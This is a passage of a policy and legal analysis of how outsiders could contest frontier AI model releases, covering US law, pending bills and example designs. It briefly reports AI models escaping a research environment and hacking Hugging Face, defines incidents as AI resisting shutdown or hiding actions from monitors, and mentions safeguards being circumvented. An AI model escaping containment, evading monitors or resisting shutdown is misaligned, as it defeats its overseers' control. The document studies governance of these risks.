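Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, because an objector who never sees a test result can't point out that the test measured the wrong thing or that the result has a more worrying explanation. This is true even when everyone involved is honest. METR says that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it. Other experts might interpret it differently if they could see it.

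Sealed decisions are also of little use to anyone else. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. If an authority rejected an objection for reasons it kept secret, the next developer wouldn't know how good its safeguards had to be, and the next objector might spend months on an argument that had already failed.

Even a parliamentary committee has had trouble seeing the evidence. The House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4 because the material was commercially sensitive (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.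 Byrne (2026) argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but each committee that gets a copy adds more readers, and Anthropic may doubt that politicians and their staff can protect a secret as well as six vetted evaluators can.

The authority could test many objections without exposing security details because the objector doesn't need the developer's evidence. A security researcher could give the authority a test, and the authority could run it on the unreleased model and report whether the safeguards held without revealing how they work. The authority would have to limit the number of attempts, since someone who could submit hundreds of slightly different tests would gradually learn where the weak points were.

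This works badly when the dispute is about judgment, such as whether the developer's monitoring would catch a model trying to deceive it. The answer may depend on thousands of internal transcripts, and somebody independent has to read them and argue the objector's side. The objector should at least get a summary detailed enough to respond to, along the lines of the 2009 British ruling. The authority's public decision should also say which findings rest on evidence the objector never saw.

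## What form could a window lawfully take?

An American agency can delay a release only if Congress has given it the power to do so, and even then the developer keeps its constitutional rights to speak and to be heard.

### Why Congress would have to act

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and the President can't usually add to them. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because no statute allowed it. An executive order could invite outsiders to comment on a model, but it couldn't make a developer wait for the outcome. The President's June order also disclaims any licensing requirement.

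The nearest existing power is export control, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5, but it would be a poor basis for a window. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's export decisions from the usual challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act. The export regulations also generally exclude software and technology that the owner has made public, so they are poorly suited to open weights. In 2022, in a case about power plants, the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic importance. Making every frontier developer wait for objections could well be such a power.

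In a commentary, LawAI, a legal research group, objects to restricting models under older laws with "no due process for the affected company" and urges Congress to fix the problem as soon as possible.

Officials could try to get the same result through pressure, but that has limits too. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books wrote to distributors about titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that this was unconstitutional censorship. If a model counts as speech, a "voluntary" window backed by the threat of export controls could fail for the same reason.

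### Whether a model counts as speech

An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. A stay on a model release would be a prior restraint if the First Amendment protects the model's weights or its outputs. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether it protects either.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final ruling followed. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third appeals court, in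 a case about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, held that code is both speech and a tool, and that the government can regulate what the tool does as long as it doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

Developers can argue that weights deserve the same protection, since scientists publish them so that others can study and build on them. But a programmer writes source code that other programmers can read, while training produces billions of numbers that even the developer can't interpret directly. That difference may not settle the matter, because a court could see weights as a means of producing speech. Paper and ink are also means of producing speech, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' use of them.

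Outputs look more like speech because people read them. But a model has no rights, so any free-speech claim would have to belong to the developer, who shaped how the model answers, or to users, who have some right to receive information. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a mother's suit over her son's suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later agreed to settle.

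Courts have occasionally allowed a prior restraint on dangerous technical information. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed much of the same information. The ruling gives some support for staying the release of a model that really helps people build weapons, but the case also shows that a stay achieves little once somebody else has published the equivalent.

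### The *Freedman* safeguards

Lawmakers could avoid betting on these arguments by writing the window as if models were speech. The rules they would need come from a case about film censorship. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have approved the film but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction and set conditions for any system that requires approval before publication:

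- The censor has to go to court to keep a film off the screen, and has to prove there that the law doesn't protect it.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, with a fixed limit, and may only preserve the existing situation.
- The court has to decide promptly.

Maryland's system failed because the cinema had to bring the case itself and could wait months for a ruling. The Court later set specific deadlines for "promptly" in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), giving customs officers who seized allegedly obscene material 14 days to start a court case and the trial court 60 days to decide it.

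Under these conditions, an objector who raised serious doubts about a model's safeguard could justify a stay of a few weeks on its release. The government could extend the stay only by proving to a judge that the release would be dangerous.

The government could argue that *Freedman* doesn't apply because the authority would be regulating what a model can do rather than what it says. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2002 about permits for large events in Chicago's parks, because officials ignored what the speakers planned to say. The argument fits a test of whether a model can break into a computer, but it fits much less well when the test is whether the model will explain how to make a virus, because the authority would be judging the content of the answer.

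### The developer's right to a hearing

The Constitution also forbids the federal government to take property without due process. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should first have told Ralls the reasons, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government didn't have to show Ralls the classified evidence. A developer would have a strong argument that it is owed at least the same process, and Anthropic got much less before it had to withdraw Fable 5.

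In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterward. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's health inspectors seize poultry they believed had gone bad, and the owner could still sue for its value. An authority could therefore stop an open-weight release on a few hours' notice if it gave the developer a prompt hearing afterward.

Lawmakers should be more careful about letting a private person's filing automatically stop a release. In 1928 the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that allowed a home for poor elderly people in one district only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property consented. The neighbors could refuse for any reason, and no official could overrule them. Appeals to the Environmental Appeals Board do suspend permits automatically, but the permit applicants never had a right to build without one. A developer can release a model today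 without asking anyone, so it would be safer for an official to screen each objection before it pauses a release.

### What the FRONTIER Act gives outsiders

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed bipartisan bill on July 23, 2026, with four other House members. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It addresses catastrophic risks, defined roughly as material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

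Members of the public could report a "critical safety incident" in confidence to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public. The definition of a critical safety incident is close to California's, so a jailbreak that a researcher found before anyone had used it would not qualify.

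The bill relies more on independent verification organizations, private auditors that the Under Secretary would license. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The auditor could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh the catastrophic risk. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An outsider could send evidence to an auditor, but the auditor wouldn't have to respond. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could dispute a company's redactions to the published report.

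The Secretary could issue an emergency order restricting a model, with or without a referral. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made new findings. Only the developer could demand a hearing. It could ask for one within ten days and get a ruling within 30. It would see everything the Secretary had relied on, and the Secretary would have to justify the order.

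The bill doesn't say who may challenge a final order in court, so a customer that lost a vital model might be able to sue. A person who sued because the agency had refused to issue an order would almost certainly lose. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and the Supreme Court held that judges normally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An objection window would need an explicit exception to that rule, or at least an appeal inside the executive branch.

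The emergency powers may also fall short of *Freedman*. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. The developer would then have to sue and show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A judge who regarded the model as speech might well reject this arrangement, while one who regarded it as a dangerous product would probably accept it.

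Still, developers would be better protected than Anthropic was in June. The government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the section on emergency orders. That might not prevent another letter like the one about Fable 5, though, because Commerce based that letter on a different risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence.

The July text would also have weakened the states' role by overriding their rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. The override extended to approvals that a state might require before a release, so it would probably have ruled out a state objection window.

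The July bill has stalled. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a committee vote in September. By mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committees, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte, though the two are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision has no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse unless someone reintroduces it.

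### What the AI Kill Switch Act gives outsiders

On the same day in July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a narrower bill. It came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

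The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system, but only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, and causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct that its developer or operator didn't intend.

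The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A request to the Secretary wouldn't suspend the order, and it would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. Users would get a notice that the order might affect them, and other outsiders would get nothing.

This bill could hardly support a challenge to a release. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a laboratory's demonstration wouldn't count, however alarming. The bill also covers only companies that offer access through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only published weights might not be covered at all.

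In August, Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to pass the AI Kill Switch bill this year (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as still in committee. It will lapse in January along with other pending bills unless Congress passes it first.

### Five designs

Neither bill contains an objection procedure, so lawmakers would have to add one. They could choose among at least five designs, all of which would have to handle security updates. If every changed version of a model had to go through a window, a developer that discovered a jailbreak could not release the fix until outsiders had considered it.

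It is probably best to let developers release repairs immediately and to hear objections afterward. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, that calls for a new risk assessment. A window could use this definition, covering those changes but not updates that only strengthen safeguards. A developer might label a more capable model a security update, so the authority would need the power to test what had changed.

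The mildest design lets anyone comment on a planned release without delaying it. It costs little to run, raises few constitutional problems and might attract useful evidence. But the developer can ignore the comments, and open weights can't be recalled once released, so evidence that arrives even a day later may be worthless.

With a screened objection, the authority quickly checks whether the evidence holds up and, if it does, suspends the release for a short, fixed time. This is the only one of the five that gives an outsider both a ruling and a chance to stop publication. It is also the hardest to run, because the authority needs testers who can start work the day an objection arrives.

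Review after release suits hosted models if the authority has to answer well-supported complaints within days, but it comes too late for open weights.

Outsiders could also object once a year to a company's safety framework, the document that sets out how it tests models and when it will hold one back. This wouldn't delay any particular model. The Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI was over an ambiguous sentence in such a framework, and an earlier objection could have forced OpenAI to clarify the sentence before it mattered. A company could also promise in its framework to offer each model through its servers for a month before publishing the weights. But reviewing a framework wouldn't reveal flaws in a particular model, such as vulnerability to a jailbreak.

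In the last design, a public objector investigates confidential tips and decides which to pursue. An employee who had seen a worrying test result could report it without appearing in the case, and the objector's staff could see secrets that a campaign group couldn't. But the person who sent the tip would have no right to a ruling.

| Design | Server-based release | Open-weight release | Urgent security update |
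|---|---|---|---|
| Comment without a stay | Useful if the authority can act later | Weak | No delay |
| Screened objection, short stay | Works, but the stay is often unnecessary | Best chance of stopping a dangerous release | Needs an exemption |
| Review after release | Good fit | Too late | No delay |
| Objection to the framework | Settles general rules early | Can set conditions for publication | Can define repairs in advance |
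| Public objector | Good for secret evidence | Works only with early access and a power to stay | Objector can wait and test afterward |

Lawmakers could combine yearly objections to frameworks with fast review of hosted models, and reserve the stay for open weights. A public objector could be available in all three.

### One model, day by day

Suppose a developer called Larch plans to offer its new model through its servers and publish the weights on the same day. Suppose also that the law gives outsiders 14 days to object and allows a stay of up to 21 days, but only on the release of open weights.

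| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Larch files a notice with Day 21 as its release date. The authority publishes the notice and a summary of the safety tests. Registered testers get access through Larch's servers. |
| 12 | A university laboratory objects. With one method of prompting, the model wrote a working attack on a patient-record program in 14 of 20 attempts. The laboratory sends the prompts to the authority in confidence and names its funders. |
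| 14 | The window closes. A rival has complained that Larch copied its model's answers, and 4,000 people have sent the same letter opposing AI. |
| 17 | The authority has reproduced the attack and found that older open models manage it only once in 20 attempts. It suspends publication of the weights until Day 38 at the latest. It rejects the other objections in writing, since neither concerns a danger listed in the law. |
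| 21 | Larch opens public access through its servers, with a new classifier that blocks the attack. |
| 24 | Larch answers the objection and submits retrained weights that refuse the laboratory's prompts. |
| 28 | At a closed hearing, the authority's testers report that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training makes the new weights comply again. |
| 33 | The authority orders Larch to hold back the weights for 60 days while the program's maker distributes a fix. |
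| 35 | The authority asks a federal court to confirm the order. Filing extends the stay until the court rules, for at most 14 days. |
| 49 | The judge finds that the authority has proved the danger, and confirms the order. |
| 52 | Larch appeals. The order stays in force unless the appeals court suspends it. |
| 93 | The order expires, and Larch can publish unless the authority proves a new case. |

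Larch's paying customers get the model on time because the new classifier protects the hosted version. Larch has to delay releasing the weights because the classifier wouldn't protect downloaded copies.

The authority goes to court on Day 35 to satisfy *Freedman*. That is 14 days after Larch would otherwise have published, and 14 days is the limit the Supreme Court set for customs officers. Larch could argue that the restraint began on Day 0, when the law first made it wait. The government's answer would be stronger if the window ran while Larch was still finishing its own tests, because the notice would then delay the release only a little.

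If the authority had ruled for Larch on Day 33, the laboratory could have appealed within two days to an independent board inside the executive branch. The board would have had to rule by Day 38, when the stay ended. A failed objection would have delayed the release of the weights by at most 17 days. The laboratory probably would have lacked standing to go on to federal court.

The schedule suits an attack that testers can repeat in an afternoon. It would work badly for biological risks, where testing whether beginners can carry out a model's instructions in a laboratory may take months. For those risks, the authority would have to accept weaker evidence, such as expert scoring of the model's answers, or require the developer to start the trial long before the notice.

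Sixty days may also be too short if many hospitals are slow to install the fix. The authority could seek another order, but each extension would need current evidence, including whether a rival had since published the weights of a model that could do the same thing. Otherwise, repeated extensions could turn a temporary restriction into a permanent ban that no one had justified.

### Other ways to catch the same dangers

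A window is one way to find flaws a developer missed. Lawmakers could put the same effort into government testing, audits, embedded assessors or liability, and there are good arguments for each.

The best argument for mandatory government testing is that it covers every model, including those that no outsider has the time or skill to examine. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, and they can demand access that a university laboratory would never get. They can also examine models that a company uses only internally, which a window for contesting releases wouldn't cover.

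Two proposals from late 2026 would have outside evaluators assess models before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, and private verification organizations would do the assessment.

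An objection window needs a formal decision that outsiders could contest, and Schiff's bill would create one. There would still be a reason for a window even with government testing. Officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon's researchers got around them, and an agency under political pressure could approve a model it had doubts about.

Advocates of independent audits point to finance, where outside accountants check a company's books before investors rely on them. An auditor who returns every six months learns more about how a company works than an objector who sees a summary for two weeks. Audits also don't delay a release unless they find a problem. The White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

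The usual weakness is that the company picks and pays its auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. The July FRONTIER Act tried to prevent such conflicts of interest by requiring auditors to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, and by revoking an auditor's license if models it approved turned out to be unsafe. The act also shielded auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which might persuade good firms to take the job but would remove one reason to be careful.

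Embedded assessors can notice a problem during training, when the developer can still fix it easily. They read the internal records that matter most for judging whether a model might deceive its developer, and they expose fewer secrets than a contested hearing would. They are probably better than a window for assessing the risk of deception. But companies currently admit them by agreement and can narrow what they see, as OpenAI did with Apollo Research. A law could guarantee their access and let them refer a serious finding to the authority, which would make them a natural source of objections.

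Under a liability regime, no official has to predict which model is dangerous. A developer that has to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to look for flaws, and it knows more about the model than any regulator. The release doesn't have to wait, and a claim for damages after the fact isn't a prior restraint. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer ran the risk of a much larger one, so that the developer pays for that risk before a catastrophe happens.

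A developer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and the developer is worth $20 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected loss is at most $200 million, so it will spend too little on prevention even if every victim wins in court. Many wouldn't win, because they would have to prove that the attacker couldn't have succeeded without the model. Requiring insurance would help with losses on the scale of a hospital shutdown, but no insurer could cover a pandemic.

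The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would suit an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where a model acted on its own and investigators could trace what it did. The Act would less clearly cover a criminal's deliberate use of downloaded weights, which is where a stay before publication would matter most.
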